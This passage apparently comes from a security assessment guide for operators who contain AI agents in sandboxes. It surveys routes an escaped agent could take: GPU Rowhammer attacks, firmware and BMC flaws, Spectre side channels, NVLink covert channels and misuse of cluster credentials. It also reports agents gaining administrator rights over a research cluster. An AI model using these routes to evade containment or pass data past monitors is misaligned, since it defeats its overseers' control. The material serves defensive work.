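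Gu and colleagues consider the difference unimportant for security because both processors are inside the trusted boundary. That is reasonable for a customer who trusts the whole chip, but an auditor looking for a flaw in attestation wouldn't know which processor's firmware to examine.

Confidential computing does little to contain an agent. It encrypts data travelling between the VM and the GPU because it assumes the attacker controls the host. An operator can use it to hide model weights from a cloud company, but it isn't evidence that the host is safe from the guest.

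### Published firmware flaws

The table lists four flaws in NVIDIA's firmware. The details come from two alerts by the UAE Cyber Security Council, the US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2024-0141 Detail*, and INCIBE, including its *CVE-2025-23301* (2025). VBIOS is start-up firmware stored on the graphics card.

| Flaw | Where | Who could exploit it | Possible consequence | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
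| CVE-2021-23201 | An internal microcontroller | A privileged user | Leaked or corrupted data, or denial of service | 7.5 |
| CVE-2024-0141 | VBIOS in eight-GPU Hopper servers | A tenant with access to a GPU | Denial of service | 6.8 |
| CVE-2025-23301 | VBIOS in HGX and DGX servers | An attacker able to set an unsafe debug level | Denial of service | 4.2 |
| CVE-2025-33187 | Root firmware of the DGX Spark, a desktop AI computer | A privileged user | Code execution, and access to protected parts of the chip | Critical |

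NVIDIA released updates for the Hopper servers and, according to the UAE Cyber Security Council, for the DGX Spark.

CVE-2024-0141 is the most relevant to a sandbox on a server, because an attacker needed only the access that a tenant already has. Its known consequence was a loss of service, not an escape. Two of the other flaws require a "privileged user". Under passthrough, an agent can have root in the guest and full use of the GPU, and an operator should assume that this meets the requirement unless NVIDIA confirms otherwise.

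A driver update normally includes new GSP firmware, but the VBIOS needs a separate update. The card also keeps some settings across restarts, including whether error correction is on. Before giving a passthrough GPU to another sandbox, the operator should check the firmware versions and these settings.

### Page tables in GPU memory

The GPU's memory management unit keeps programs apart much as a CPU's does. It translates each program's addresses through page tables, which the kernel driver sets up so that no address leads to another program's data. A page table entry can point to the host's main memory as well as the GPU's own.

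The tables are in the same GPU memory chips as the programs' data. The driver may have filled in every entry correctly, but if a physical fault then changes one, the GPU will use the wrong address. Neither an audit of the driver nor a proof about its code would rule this out.

### Rowhammer

Rowhammer is a way of causing such faults deliberately. Dynamic memory (DRAM) stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell and arranges the cells in rows. If a program accesses one row often enough in a short time, cells in neighbouring rows can lose enough charge to flip their bits. A program can therefore change data it has no permission to access. Researchers discovered the effect in CPU memory more than a decade ago and have since used it to gain root access and escape from sandboxes. Memory manufacturers added circuits that refresh rows at risk, but these offer limited protection. Individual chips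 also vary in how easily their bits flip, so a test on one card is only a rough guide to another.

*GPUHammer* (2025), by Lin, Qu and Saileshwar of the University of Toronto, reported the first Rowhammer bit flips on a discrete NVIDIA graphics card, the RTX A6000. It is a workstation card that some cloud companies also rent out. The researchers found only eight flips in the four memory banks they tested, with error-correcting code (ECC) off. ECC stores extra bits so that the memory can repair small errors.

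One bit flip was enough to ruin another user's model on the same GPU. In the worst case, an image-recognition model's accuracy fell from 80% to 0.02%. The model stored each weight as a 16-bit floating-point number, in which the exponent bits set a power of two. Changing the highest exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 2^16, or 65,536, and one weight that large can dominate the calculation.

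The damage depended heavily on the flip's position. Of the four flips the researchers tried, two ruined all five models and two changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. They found no flip that did comparable damage to models with 32-bit weights. The attack also didn't reach the host. Even so, an operator who uses one model to monitor an agent should run the monitor on a different physical GPU from the agent's code.

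NVIDIA responded in July 2025 by recommending ECC. According to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*, Hopper and Blackwell cards that have ECC built into the memory chips use it automatically. On workstation cards like the A6000, the operator has to turn it on.

### GPUBreach

The Hacker News (2026) reported in April that a larger Toronto group had developed a more powerful attack. *GPUBreach* again used an RTX A6000 with ECC off, but it corrupted the GPU's page tables rather than a model's weights. A CUDA program with no special rights could then read and change all of the GPU's memory.

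The researchers extracted secret keys from an NVIDIA cryptography library and copied a language model's weights. They also altered cuBLAS code in GPU memory, which reduced models' accuracy to as little as 0%. Finally, they used the compromised GPU to gain root access to the host with the IOMMU enabled. This last step didn't require a shared GPU, so giving an agent its own card would not have prevented it.

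ECC would have stopped the attack as published. It slows these cards by up to 10% and takes about 6% of their memory, and the group found two cloud companies that left it off by default. An operator who runs untrusted code on such a card should enable ECC despite the slowdown and lost memory.

The group told NVIDIA about the attack in November 2025, and NVIDIA replied that it might update its existing Rowhammer notice. Google paid a $600 reward, compared with $250,000 for Januscape. The amount may reflect which GPUs Google uses more than the danger to someone who owns an A6000.

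*GPUBreach* demonstrated real bit flips on only one model of card. The final step, from the GPU to the host, depended on flaws in NVIDIA's driver and worked on versions from 545.23.08 to 580.95.05. It also worked with simulated flips on a laptop RTX 3080 and an L4 server card, so the driver weakness is more widespread than the memory weakness.

### What an IOMMU cannot check

The driver and the GPU exchange messages through buffers in the host's main memory, so the IOMMU has to let the GPU write to those buffers. The IOMMU checks the address of each write but not the contents, so it won't block a compromised GPU from putting a false length or position in a message. If the driver uses that value without checking it, the driver may write outside the buffer, into kernel memory that the GPU could not have reached directly.

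A hypervisor faces the same problem with messages from a guest, and its developers generally assume the guest is hostile. Driver developers have had less reason to distrust the hardware their code controls. *GPUBreach* cites Thunderclap, earlier research in which a malicious device attacked an operating system despite the IOMMU. That attacker had to connect custom hardware to the machine, whereas an attacker using a GPU may only need to run a program on it. This possibility also makes seL4's assumption that DMA devices are absent or well behaved hard to defend for a GPU that runs an agent's code.

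To fix this, the driver should copy each message to memory the GPU can't change, check every value in the copy, and use only the copy. Otherwise, the GPU could change a value after the driver checks it, an error similar to the one in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit. The researchers found that some of the driver's checks were debugging aids, which NVIDIA's release builds leave out. An audit of the source code could easily miss this difference, so an assessor should ask NVIDIA which released versions treat data from the GPU as untrusted.

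Passthrough moves the flawed driver into the guest, but the IOMMU's address checks and any host software that reads data from the GPU still have to work.

### GPUThor and error correction

For about a year, ECC seemed an adequate defense against Rowhammer on these cards. It adds check bits to each block of data, chosen so that any two valid patterns differ in at least four bits. If one bit flips, the result is still closest to the correct pattern, so the memory controller can repair it. If two bits flip, the result may be equally close to several valid patterns, so the controller can detect the error but not repair it. Three flips can leave the data one bit away from a wrong but valid pattern. The controller may then "repair" the data to that pattern and report no serious error.

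The early GPU attacks produced so few bit flips that three in one small block seemed very unlikely. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports about 114,000 flips per gigabyte on an A6000 with ECC off, compared with 16 in *GPUHammer*. It also reports flips on the RTX A4000, A4500 and A5000. The four cards had a total of 387 double-bit errors and two triple-bit errors, all in a small part of each card's memory. An attack on the host that would have taken 21.9 hours with the *GPUHammer* method took 1.1 minutes, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026).

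Lin and colleagues could test with ECC on only on their own A6000, because the cloud provider that supplied the other cards didn't offer the option. The results differed with the state of the IOMMU:

| Conditions on the A6000 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| ECC on | About one uncorrectable error an hour, each of which stopped every program on the GPU until a reset |
| ECC on, IOMMU off | Root on the host, using errors that ECC detected but couldn't repair |
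| ECC on, IOMMU on | Root on the host, using one triple-bit error that ECC repaired wrongly |

Lin and colleagues estimated that the crashes alone would make a cloud server unavailable for about five and a half hours a day. The card flagged itself as defective within 18 hours of testing. To become root, the researchers first needed about four days to study the individual card, and the main part of the attack then took less than two minutes.

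The Next Web reported that the attack gained root on all four cards with ECC on, but Lin and colleagues demonstrated this only on the A6000. With the IOMMU also on, the result depends on a single error on one card. It shows that ECC and an IOMMU together don't guarantee safety, but it provides little evidence of how often an attacker would succeed.

NVIDIA published new guidance on 21 August 2026. According to a summary by OSG (2026), NVIDIA recommends using ECC together with a properly configured IOMMU, which it says can block or substantially limit the route to the host. "Substantially limit" is more accurate, given the last row of the table. The attack has no CVE number, so a scanner that looks for known CVEs won't warn about it. Updating the driver doesn't solve the hardware problem, though better checks in the driver could close the known route to the host.

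OSG also advises its members to watch for memory errors and unexpected GPU resets. The four days of preparation give an operator some chance of noticing an attack, but the error reports have gaps. A triple-bit error that ECC repairs wrongly doesn't cause the card to retire the damaged row, and the count of corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand, so an alarm should respond to even a small unexplained rise in corrected errors. Ending sandboxes after a few hours and assigning new ones to different cards would make the preparation harder.

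The Toronto group planned to publish its code on 15 November. Operators should now assume that others can repeat the attack on an A6000.

### Data-centre GPUs and partitioned GPUs

The cards on which these attacks worked all use GDDR6, a type of graphics memory. The GPUs that train and run the largest models mostly use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips in the same package as the processor. The Toronto researchers tested several other cards as well:

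| Memory | GPUs | Bit flips found |
|---|---|---|
| GDDR6 | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000 | Yes |
| GDDR6 | A10, L4, L40, laptop RTX 3080, newer RTX workstation cards | No |
| GDDR6X | RTX 4090 | No |
| HBM2 | A30 | No |
| HBM2e | A100 | No, with the weaker *GPUHammer* method |

NVIDIA also reported no flips on the HBM2e devices tested with the *GPUThor* method, according to CyberInsider (2026). These negative results are useful but limited, because *GPUThor* tested one gigabyte of memory on each of the additional cards, and a different access pattern might succeed where its patterns failed. New patterns have already done so on the A6000, where the number of known flips rose more than 7,000-fold in about a year.

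HBM isn't immune to Rowhammer. *Read Disturbance in High Bandwidth Memory* (Olgun and Osseiran, 2023) reports bit flips in six HBM2 chips on special test boards, which give researchers far more direct control over the memory than a CUDA program has on a GPU. It also reports an undocumented defence in one modern chip. Nobody has yet shown a program causing Rowhammer flips on a data-centre GPU with HBM. That is a good reason to prefer those GPUs for running an agent's code, but it doesn't prove they are safe.

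Newer types of HBM have ECC inside the memory chips. This makes an attack harder, but it also makes a negative test result harder to interpret, because the chips may correct single bit flips before researchers can see them. Lin and colleagues argue that silent triple-bit errors would still let an attacker gain root on server GPUs such as the A100. The Next Web treats this as an open question about the A100. Nobody has demonstrated a way to produce such errors on HBM.

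Most of the evidence on partitioned GPUs is reasoning from their design. Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) gives each partition separate memory channels, so two customers' data don't share a memory bank. *GPUHammer* concludes that this would prevent its attack on another customer's model, as would confidential computing, which gives whole GPUs to a single VM. But an attacker who wants root on the host doesn't need to damage another customer's data, and *GPUBreach* lists both arrangements as "unknown". Its attack doesn't work when several vGPUs take turns on one card, because this disables a memory feature the attack needs.

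MIG also depends on software to set up the partitions correctly. Vulners' *CVE-2026-24197* describes a flaw in NVIDIA's Linux driver that could corrupt data or hang the GPU while an operator is changing the partitions. It would be sensible to stop all untrusted programs on a GPU before repartitioning it.

### Leftover data and leaks between GPUs

An agent may also learn another user's data without breaking any boundary if the GPU doesn't clear its memory between programs. In 2014, researchers recovered images of web pages from leftover data in GPU memory. INCIBE's *CVE-2021-34399* (2021) records a similar but smaller problem, where a privileged user could read data from registers that an NVIDIA microcontroller had not cleared.

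The best-known case is LeftoverLocals, which Tyler Sorensen and Heidy Khlaaf published in 2024. On some GPUs from AMD, Apple and Qualcomm, one program could read data that another had left in local memory, a small, fast working area inside the GPU. The researchers used this flaw to reconstruct a language model's responses to another user. NVIDIA's GPUs were not affected.

An operator who gives a GPU to one sandbox after another should clear its memory and reset the device between sandboxes, then test that this works. A simple test is to fill the GPU's memory with a recognisable pattern in one sandbox and search for the pattern from the next. The test needs to include local memory and registers, because clearing the main memory alone would not have prevented LeftoverLocals.

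Clearing memory doesn't help when two programs run at the same time. AI servers often connect their GPUs with NVLink, NVIDIA's fast data link. A program on one GPU can affect how long another GPU's memory accesses or transfers take, and a second program can measure the delays. Two cooperating programs can use the delays to send messages (a covert channel). An attacker may also use them to learn something about another program's work (a side channel).

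*Spy in the GPU-box* (2023) reported both side channels and covert channels in servers with several GPUs, and *NVBleed* (2025) reported both through the NVIDIA link itself. *GPUBreach* notes that earlier attacks like these had recovered parameters of machine-learning models. For an AI developer, covert channels may be the greater concern, since an agent with no network connection could use one to pass data to a program that has a connection. Passthrough doesn't prevent this if the operator gives linked GPUs to different VMs. The safest arrangement is to give all the linked GPUs in a server to the same sandbox, or to turn off the links between GPUs in different sandboxes.

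## Checking server firmware, processors and interconnects

Several parts of a server, including the GPU, run their own closed software. The motherboard has a management controller, some network cards have processors, and the main CPU runs low-level code that its manufacturer can update. Few operators examine these parts. An assessor with limited time should start with the ones that sandboxed code can reach directly.

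| Layer | How sandboxed code could reach it |
|---|---|
| CPU caches and branch predictors | Directly, because every program uses them |
| Remote memory access over InfiniBand or Ethernet | Directly, if the sandbox has a network device that supports it; otherwise only after an escape |
| NVLink | Directly, if the sandbox has a linked GPU; otherwise only after an escape |
| Network card with its own processors | Ordinary requests directly, under passthrough; its settings and firmware only with administrator access |
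| Management controller | Only after an escape, unless the sandbox can reach the management network |
| Boot firmware | Only after an escape that gives administrator access to the host, or with physical access |
| CPU microcode | Only after an escape that gives kernel-level access to the host |

The table covers agents that start in a container or VM. An agent with root on a whole physical server (a "bare metal" machine) doesn't need to escape, so the last three layers are exposed from the start unless separate hardware protects them.

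### The management controller

The baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small computer on the motherboard that lets administrators manage the server remotely. It runs independently of the main CPU and works even when the server is shut down, as TechRadar's *Experts warn Supermicro motherboards can be infected with "unremovable" new malware* explains. Whoever controls the BMC has much the same power as someone with physical access to the server, and the host kernel can do little to stop them.

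In March 2025 the firmware security company Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in MegaRAC, BMC software that AMI supplies to server makers. The flaw, CVE-2024-54085, let an attacker bypass the login and had the maximum severity score of 10.0, according to The Hacker News (2025). The attacker could then control the server, install malware, alter firmware or ruin parts of the motherboard. SecurityWeek's *Critical AMI BMC Vulnerability Exposes Servers to Disruption, Takeover* notes that the flaw resembled an authentication flaw Eclypsium had reported in the same software in 2023. Attackers later exploited the new flaw, and the US government added it to its catalogue of exploited flaws on 25 June 2025, with a deadline of 16 July for dealing with it, according to NIST's *CVE-2024-54085*.

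An attacker could exploit the flaw either over the management network or from the host through an internal connection to the BMC. Putting BMCs on a separate network blocks only the first route. An agent that had escaped to the host could still have tried the second, so operators should also turn off the internal connection if they don't need it. The server's maker supplies the fix as a BMC update, so an operator who patches only Linux will miss it.

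A different check failed at Supermicro, which makes many AI servers. Its BMCs should install only firmware with a valid signature, but a flaw disclosed in January 2025 (CVE-2024-10237) let an attacker's altered firmware pass the check. Ivanov (2026), in *Have you patched?*, recounts how the security company Binarly bypassed the fix (CVE-2025-7937) and found a similar flaw in other Supermicro products (CVE-2025-6198). Supermicro's fixes for both flaws also failed, and it released patches for the resulting vulnerabilities, CVE-2025-12006 and CVE-2025-12007, in January 2026.

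Binarly reviewed the new code on two motherboards and concluded that this time the fixes worked. Ivanov still had reservations, because Supermicro had not replaced its signing keys and because, on one board, the new checks ran in the BMC's ordinary operating system instead of the protected environment used before. Someone who already had root on that BMC might therefore bypass the checks.

These flaws are less urgent for a sandbox than AMI's, because the attacker has to get the altered firmware installed through the BMC. Binarly's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* gives the example of tricking an administrator into installing it. In September 2025, the US government recorded no exploitation of CVE-2025-7937 but rated its technical impact "total" (reproduced in GCVE, 2025).

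The flaws do make it harder to clean up after an escape. Malicious BMC firmware survives both a restart of the BMC and a reinstall of the host's operating system. In 2019 Eclypsium rented a bare-metal server from IBM, made a harmless change to the BMC's firmware and returned the machine. When it rented the same server again, the change was still there. An operator should therefore rebuild the host and check the BMC's firmware after a suspected escape, and before giving a bare-metal server to another agent.

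AWS describes a hardware defence against this problem. A security chip on its motherboards sits between the BMC and the CPU and intercepts attempts to change stored firmware. When the server starts, the chip holds the BMC and CPU in reset until a separate card has verified their firmware. Even a customer with a bare-metal server can't update the firmware from the main CPU. This is much stronger than relying on the host kernel to guard the firmware, although the evidence for it comes mostly from AWS itself.

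### Boot firmware

Boot firmware, often still called the BIOS, prepares the memory and devices and loads the host's kernel or hypervisor. The modern kind, UEFI, includes Secure Boot, which refuses unsigned software. Boot firmware also sets up protections that later layers depend on. Part of the firmware stays in memory after boot, and on x86 servers that part runs in System Management Mode, which has more privilege than the host kernel.

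An attacker usually needs administrator or physical access to the host to tamper with its firmware, processors or interconnects. LogoFAIL, a group of flaws that Binarly published in 2023, is typical. The flaws were in code that displays a logo at start-up, and they let an attacker with administrator access run code before the operating system loaded, even with Secure Boot on.

PixieFail, which Quarkslab published in 2024, is a set of nine flaws in widely used UEFI code for starting a computer over a network. An attacker could exploit some of them just by being on the same local network as a server that was starting up. Large clusters often start their servers this way, so an assessor should check that no sandbox can reach the network used for startup.

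### Microcode and EntrySign

Microcode is code inside the CPU that determines how some of its instructions work. Intel and AMD release updates, which the boot firmware or operating system loads each time the server starts. The CPU should accept an update only if the manufacturer signed it.

Google researchers found that AMD's signature check was weak enough for them to load their own microcode, a flaw they named EntrySign. In a conference summary, Rizzo, Janke and colleagues report that they could change how instructions behave on every AMD CPU from Zen to Zen 4. TechSpot reports that AMD later confirmed Zen 5 was vulnerable too.

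Every layer above the CPU depends on instructions working as documented. A hypervisor relies on the CPU to apply its memory tables, and seL4's proof assumes hardware that matches the formal model. If someone has altered the microcode, software that hasn't changed since its audit can still fail to provide isolation.

EntrySign was less dangerous for sandboxes than it sounds, because the attacker needed kernel-level access from outside a VM, according to AleksandarK's *AMD "Zen 1" to "Zen 4" Processors Affected by Microcode Signature Verification*. An agent with root in a guest would have to escape the VM to get that access. EntrySign would then mainly have helped it to hide on the host or to attack software that the host isn't supposed to control. Microcode updates disappear when the CPU loses power, so a full restart removes a malicious one unless the attacker has also changed the software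 that loads it.

Operating system updates can't completely fix EntrySign. Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) says users need a new BIOS from the server's maker. An assessor should therefore ask for the BIOS version of each AMD host.

### Confidential VMs with a hostile host

EntrySign was more serious for confidential VMs, which are meant to stay secure even if an attacker controls the host. Tenable's *CVE-2024-56161* lists loss of confidentiality and integrity as the consequence for a guest under SEV-SNP, AMD's version of the technology. A design like Airlock would lose its main advantage on an unpatched SEV-SNP server.

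Two more attacks on SEV-SNP became public in November 2026. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) describes both:

| | Mior | Skyfall |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker must control | The hypervisor, the BIOS and a device such as a graphics card | The hypervisor |
| What researchers achieved | Read and changed a confidential VM's memory, and faked its attestation report | Read saved register values and a disk-encryption key |
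| AMD's first fix, dated 12 August | SEV firmware | Microcode |
| Platform firmware for server makers | Planned for December | Planned for November |

Mior worked in all 1,000 attempts on one Zen 5 server chip. Its discoverers at ETH Zurich think Zen 3 and Zen 4 chips may be vulnerable but did not test them. The Skyfall researchers made the key easier to capture by changing the guest's kernel, though they say a real attacker could use another method. They also report in *SKYFALL* that the attack exposed decrypted microcode and protected System Management Mode memory.

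The ETH Zurich team says that Mior gives an attacker nothing new against ordinary VMs, because those already trust the host and its firmware. Mior is a greater concern for operators who use confidential VMs to keep an escaped agent away from a monitor or model weights. For them, the BIOS updates are urgent, like kernel patches.

### What a program can learn from the CPU

Code in a sandbox can use side channels in the CPU to read data from outside the sandbox without escaping first. To save time, a CPU guesses which way a program will branch and starts work before it knows whether the guess is right. It discards the results of a wrong guess, but the data it loaded stays in the cache. In a Spectre attack, which researchers first published in 2018, the attacker causes wrong guesses inside more privileged software and then measures memory access times to work out what that software loaded.

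These attacks read data without changing it, so they aren't escapes in themselves. They threaten containment when the exposed memory holds something that would help an agent escape, such as an administrator's password.

The table compares VMScape with later and related results. Its figures come from Semiconductor Engineering's *New Spectre Branch Target Injection, Spectre-BTI, Attack Primitives On CPUs (ETH Zurich)*, *Branch Privilege Injection*, Trujillo and Yan's *TONTOU*, and two articles from The Hacker News, *Side-Channel Attack* and *Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data* (2026).

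| Result | What leaked, and to whom | Where researchers measured it | Leak rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branch Privilege Injection, 2025 | Kernel memory, to an ordinary program | Intel Raptor Cove | 5.6 KiB per second |
| VMScape, September 2025 | QEMU's memory on the host, to a guest | AMD Zen 4 | 32 bytes per second |
| Interrupt injection, August 2026 | Kernel memory, to an ordinary program | AMD Zen 2 | 5.47 bytes per second |
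| Cloudflare Workers, August 2026 | An access token, to another user's code | Cloudflare's live service | Up to 12 bits per second |
| Turin flaws, November 2026 | Other programs' or kernel data, to code on the same core | AMD Zen 5 (no measurement reported) | None reported |

The VMScape attack matters most to operators who use VMs. ETH Zurich researchers showed that a malicious guest could read QEMU's memory by influencing the branch predictor while QEMU was running on the host. The attack reads 32 bytes per second, so copying a gigabyte would take about a year, but an attacker rarely needs that much data. The researchers found and extracted a disk-encryption key in about 18 minutes, according to SecurityWeek's *VMScape*.

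*CVE-2025-40300 / VMScape* (Solar Designer, 2025) quotes the Linux documentation's list of affected CPUs, which covers every AMD Zen generation, Hygon's related chips, and Intel's Skylake, Cascade Lake, and Alder Lake and later, with some exceptions. Servers that use the Xen hypervisor were not affected because Xen handles virtual devices differently.

Linux now clears the branch predictor after a guest has run and before a program such as QEMU resumes. Linux Adictos' *VMScape Spectre-BTI* reports a typical overhead of about 1%. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-40300* notes that the overhead is highest for workloads that switch often between the guest and QEMU, so a VM with busy simulated devices will slow down more than one that mostly computes. When two threads share a core, some processors need a further setting for full protection. Linux prints a warning if that setting is missing, so an assessor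 can ask to see the host's logs.

Interrupt injection is a greater danger to containers than to VMs, because containers share the host's kernel. Trujillo and Yan, of MIT, found that an ordinary program could undo a Spectre defence after the kernel applied it but before the kernel relied on it. With Linux's default defences on, their program read kernel memory with about 92% accuracy. It located the file of password hashes in five of ten attempts, and attempts took 18 minutes on average. In a VM, the same program would have read the memory of the guest's kernel, which an assessor should already assume is compromised.

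AMD's *Safe RET Interrupt Vulnerability* (2026) attributes the problem to the way Linux implemented the defence and lists Zen 1 to Zen 4 as affected. Intel's *TONTOU* (2026) offers no new guidance, since Intel has not seen a complete attack on its CPUs. Trujillo and Yan made Intel CPUs guess wrongly in the kernel, but they built the full attack only for Zen 2. Linux has since received a fix. The researchers warned that one alternative, clearing the predictor on every entry to the kernel, would slow a machine considerably. They said it was unclear how much another, blocking interrupts at the vulnerable moment, would affect performance.

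The newest result concerns AMD's current server CPUs, code-named Turin. AMD had said that Zen 5 was not vulnerable to two flaws it disclosed in July 2025. It corrected this in November 2026 and added a third flaw, CVE-2026-0004. According to AMD's *Technical Guidance for Mitigating Transient Scheduler Attacks* (2025), one of the original flaws can leak data from a hypervisor to a guest and from one guest to another. Google says it has protected its hosts against both, but customers still have to patch the guest's kernel and stop and start the VM.

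Operators with their own Turin servers need new firmware as well as a new kernel. AMD warns that the fix may reduce performance, though the press coverage includes no figure. As of 12 November, Debian had fixed the new flaw only in its unstable branch. An assessor who accepted in 2025 that "Zen 5 is not affected" would have been wrong for more than a year, through no fault of their own.

This problem is harder for sandboxes that separate programs inside one language runtime, because attacker and victim may share a process. Cloudflare Workers runs many users' code this way. Researchers leaked a token from one of their own programs to another on the live service, at 360 times the rate of a 2021 attack. Cloudflare has since strengthened its isolation and reports no sign of real attacks. In September 2026 the VUSec research group published another Spectre variant. According to *New Spectre v2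 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks* (Kovacs, 2026), it targets the compilers that browsers, language runtimes and the operating system kernel use to produce machine code while a program runs.

New variants keep appearing, so it makes sense to reduce what customers share on a CPU as well as patching each flaw. AWS gives most of its VMs their own cores for as long as they run, so customers don't share threads or the two fastest levels of cache. Its cheaper "burstable" VMs may take turns on a core, and AWS clears the core's state between them. Some small VMs still share the slower last-level cache. Dedicated cores wouldn't stop VMScape on an ordinary host, since a guest and its own QEMU process can use the same core. AWS's design helps against VMScape because it runs the code for virtual disks and networks on separate cards.

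Operators can also keep valuable data off the host. Vercel's firewall handles customers' keys in host memory that a side channel might expose, so handling them on another machine would be safer.

### Networks that read and write memory

Training a large model can take thousands of GPUs, and the servers that hold them have to exchange results constantly. Ordinary networking is too slow for this because each server's kernel has to process the data. Remote direct memory access (RDMA) lets one server's network card read or write another server's memory with almost no work by either CPU.

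A program first registers a region of its memory with the network card, which issues a key for that region. The program sends the key and the region's address to its partner on the other server. When the partner's request arrives, the card checks the key, the address range and whether the request may write, then carries it out by DMA without involving the receiving server's kernel.

This traffic commonly runs over InfiniBand or RoCE. InfiniBand has its own cables and switches. A program called the subnet manager assigns every port to one or more partitions, and ports reject traffic from partitions they don't belong to. RoCE carries RDMA over Ethernet, where operators separate customers with virtual networks and rules in the switches. Whoever controls the subnet manager or the switches controls the isolation, so sandboxed code must not be able to reach either.

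In *ReDMArk* (2021), researchers at ETH Zurich found that the card's checks were not enough to stop an attacker on the network or on a connected machine, partly because some cards issued predictable keys. *Throwhammer* (2018), from a group that included researchers at VUSec, showed that RDMA traffic could cause Rowhammer bit flips in another server's memory. Some of the same researchers later reported in *NetCAT* that network traffic could reveal activity in a server's CPU cache, including the timing of someone's keystrokes.

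All three were laboratory studies that predate the networks in current AI clusters. They show that the danger is real but are weak evidence of how today's equipment would perform. The firmware in most cards and switches is closed, so an operator who wants better evidence has to ask the vendor or run tests.

For an AI sandbox, RDMA's bypass of the kernel may matter more than any of these flaws. A host firewall inspects traffic that passes through the kernel, so it misses RDMA traffic. If a container has an RDMA device, the operator has to treat it as a separate egress path and enforce the rules in the network card or the switch. A sandbox that uses only one server doesn't need an RDMA device.

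NVLink connects GPUs more directly. It originally linked GPUs within one server, but in some of NVIDIA's newer systems it joins 72 GPUs across a rack. Each GPU's page tables determine which memory on other GPUs a program can use. NVIDIA's Fabric Manager software can also configure the switches so that separate groups of GPUs can't reach each other. These controls don't prevent the timing channels that *NVBleed* reported, and they rely on closed firmware. An assessor should find out which machine runs the Fabric Manager, because an agent that escaped to that machine might be able to change the groups.

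### Network cards with their own processors

Some network cards, such as NVIDIA's BlueField and AWS's Nitro Cards, contain a small computer with its own memory and operating system. Such a card can run the firewall that limits a sandbox's outbound traffic. If the host can't control the card, an agent that takes over the host can't change the firewall's rules, whereas it could in a design like Vercel's.

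The card can also present itself as many virtual network devices, one for each VM, so that each VM exchanges data with the card directly. AWS uses this method, called SR-IOV, and its hypervisor contains no networking code. A guest's packets therefore don't pass through a host kernel's IPv4 code, where PwnEscape was found. But the operator then depends on the card's firmware and on the IOMMU, which has to keep each virtual device within its own VM's memory.

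AWS has stronger evidence that its cards are secure than a clean record. It reports proving that the code that reads control messages in its main Nitro Card has no memory-safety errors, whatever arrives over the network. It has also applied formal methods to the card's earliest start-up code. These proofs cover only part of the firmware. The rest of AWS's case is that the cards accept a limited set of requests from the main board and raise an alarm if hypervisor code tries to contact them in any other way.

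In some BlueField modes, the host's administrator can also manage the card, so an agent that gained root on the host could switch off the card's firewall. NVIDIA offers a "zero-trust" mode that removes this access. An operator who relies on the card for containment should turn that mode on, then test it by logging in to the host as root and trying to change a firewall rule.

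## Checking cluster software and permitted network services

A firewall on a network card enforces whatever rules it receives. In large installations, those rules often come from cluster software, which also decides what runs on which server. An agent can therefore get around a well-built VM by obtaining a credential for the cluster software or by misusing a service that the firewall allows, and agents did both in 2026.

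### What a cluster credential can do

Kubernetes, Slurm and Ray all divide work among many servers, but they differ in whom they trust.

| Software | Typical use | Whom it trusts |
|---|---|---|
| Kubernetes | Running containers and restarting those that fail | Accounts with listed permissions |
| Slurm | Queuing jobs on shared research computers | Linux user accounts, usually vouched for by a secret key that all the machines share |
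| Ray | Splitting one Python program across many machines | For years, anyone who could connect to it |

Kubernetes has a central server that accepts requests, such as to start a container, and a program on each host that carries them out, normally as root. Most containers get the usual restrictions, but monitoring and storage software often needs a container with access to the host's files and devices. An agent with a credential that permits such containers can have Kubernetes start one and use it to control a host, even if the hypervisor around the agent's original sandbox works perfectly.

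By default, Kubernetes gives each container a credential, which has few permissions unless somebody adds more. Most sandboxes don't need one. An assessor should ask for a list of every credential that code in the sandbox could read, with the permissions each one grants.

A written policy is weak evidence that a cluster actually limits what its workloads can do. In 2024, OpenAI described how it used Kubernetes roles to limit research workloads to the permissions they needed, but in July 2026 its own agents gained administrator rights over one of its research clusters.

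Flaws in add-on software can also expose a cluster's credentials. In March 2025, Wiz disclosed IngressNightmare (CVE-2025-1974), a flaw in ingress-nginx, a popular component that directs web traffic to containers. An attacker could make part of the component run code by sending it a malicious request, without logging in. By default, the component could read every secret stored in the cluster, so the attacker could usually take over all of it. The flaw scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity, and versions 1.11.5 and 1.12.1 fixed it.

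Wiz estimated that 43% of cloud environments were vulnerable and found more than 6,500 clusters that exposed the ingress-nginx component to the internet. Sandboxes in other vulnerable clusters were also at risk, because an attacker needed only access to the cluster's internal network, which an ordinary container has unless the operator restricts it. The Kubernetes project announced in November 2025 that it would stop fixing ingress-nginx after March 2026, so an assessor who finds it still running should ask who maintains it.

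Ray's best-known weakness was that its job service, by design, ran any code it received without asking for a password. Anyscale, the company behind Ray, disputed that this was a flaw (CVE-2023-48022) because its documentation told operators to keep Ray on a trusted network, but many didn't. In March 2024 the security company Oligo reported that attackers had taken over hundreds of exposed Ray clusters since at least September 2023, stealing credentials and mining cryptocurrency on the GPUs. When Oligo reported a second campaign in November 2025, it counted more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, though not all of them were necessarily attacked.

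Ray 2.52 added an optional access token, which keeps strangers out but doesn't separate the jobs of people who have it from one another. An operator who lets an agent submit Ray jobs should assume that the agent controls every machine in that cluster, and give it its own cluster.

Slurm's shared key creates a similar problem, because an agent that gained root on one machine could use the key to pose as another user. Slurm's permissions have also had flaws, including one (CVE-2025-43904) that let a user with limited management rights make someone else an administrator. Slurm's developers fixed that flaw in May 2025.

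### Services inside the firewall

An operator who blocks the internet usually still lets a sandbox contact a few internal services. Some of these have internet access themselves.

A package mirror supplies the software libraries that most programming tasks need. Some mirrors hold a fixed copy of these libraries, while others are proxies that download a package from a public registry when a sandbox first requests it. A proxy needs an internet connection, so a flaw in it can give the agent a connection too.

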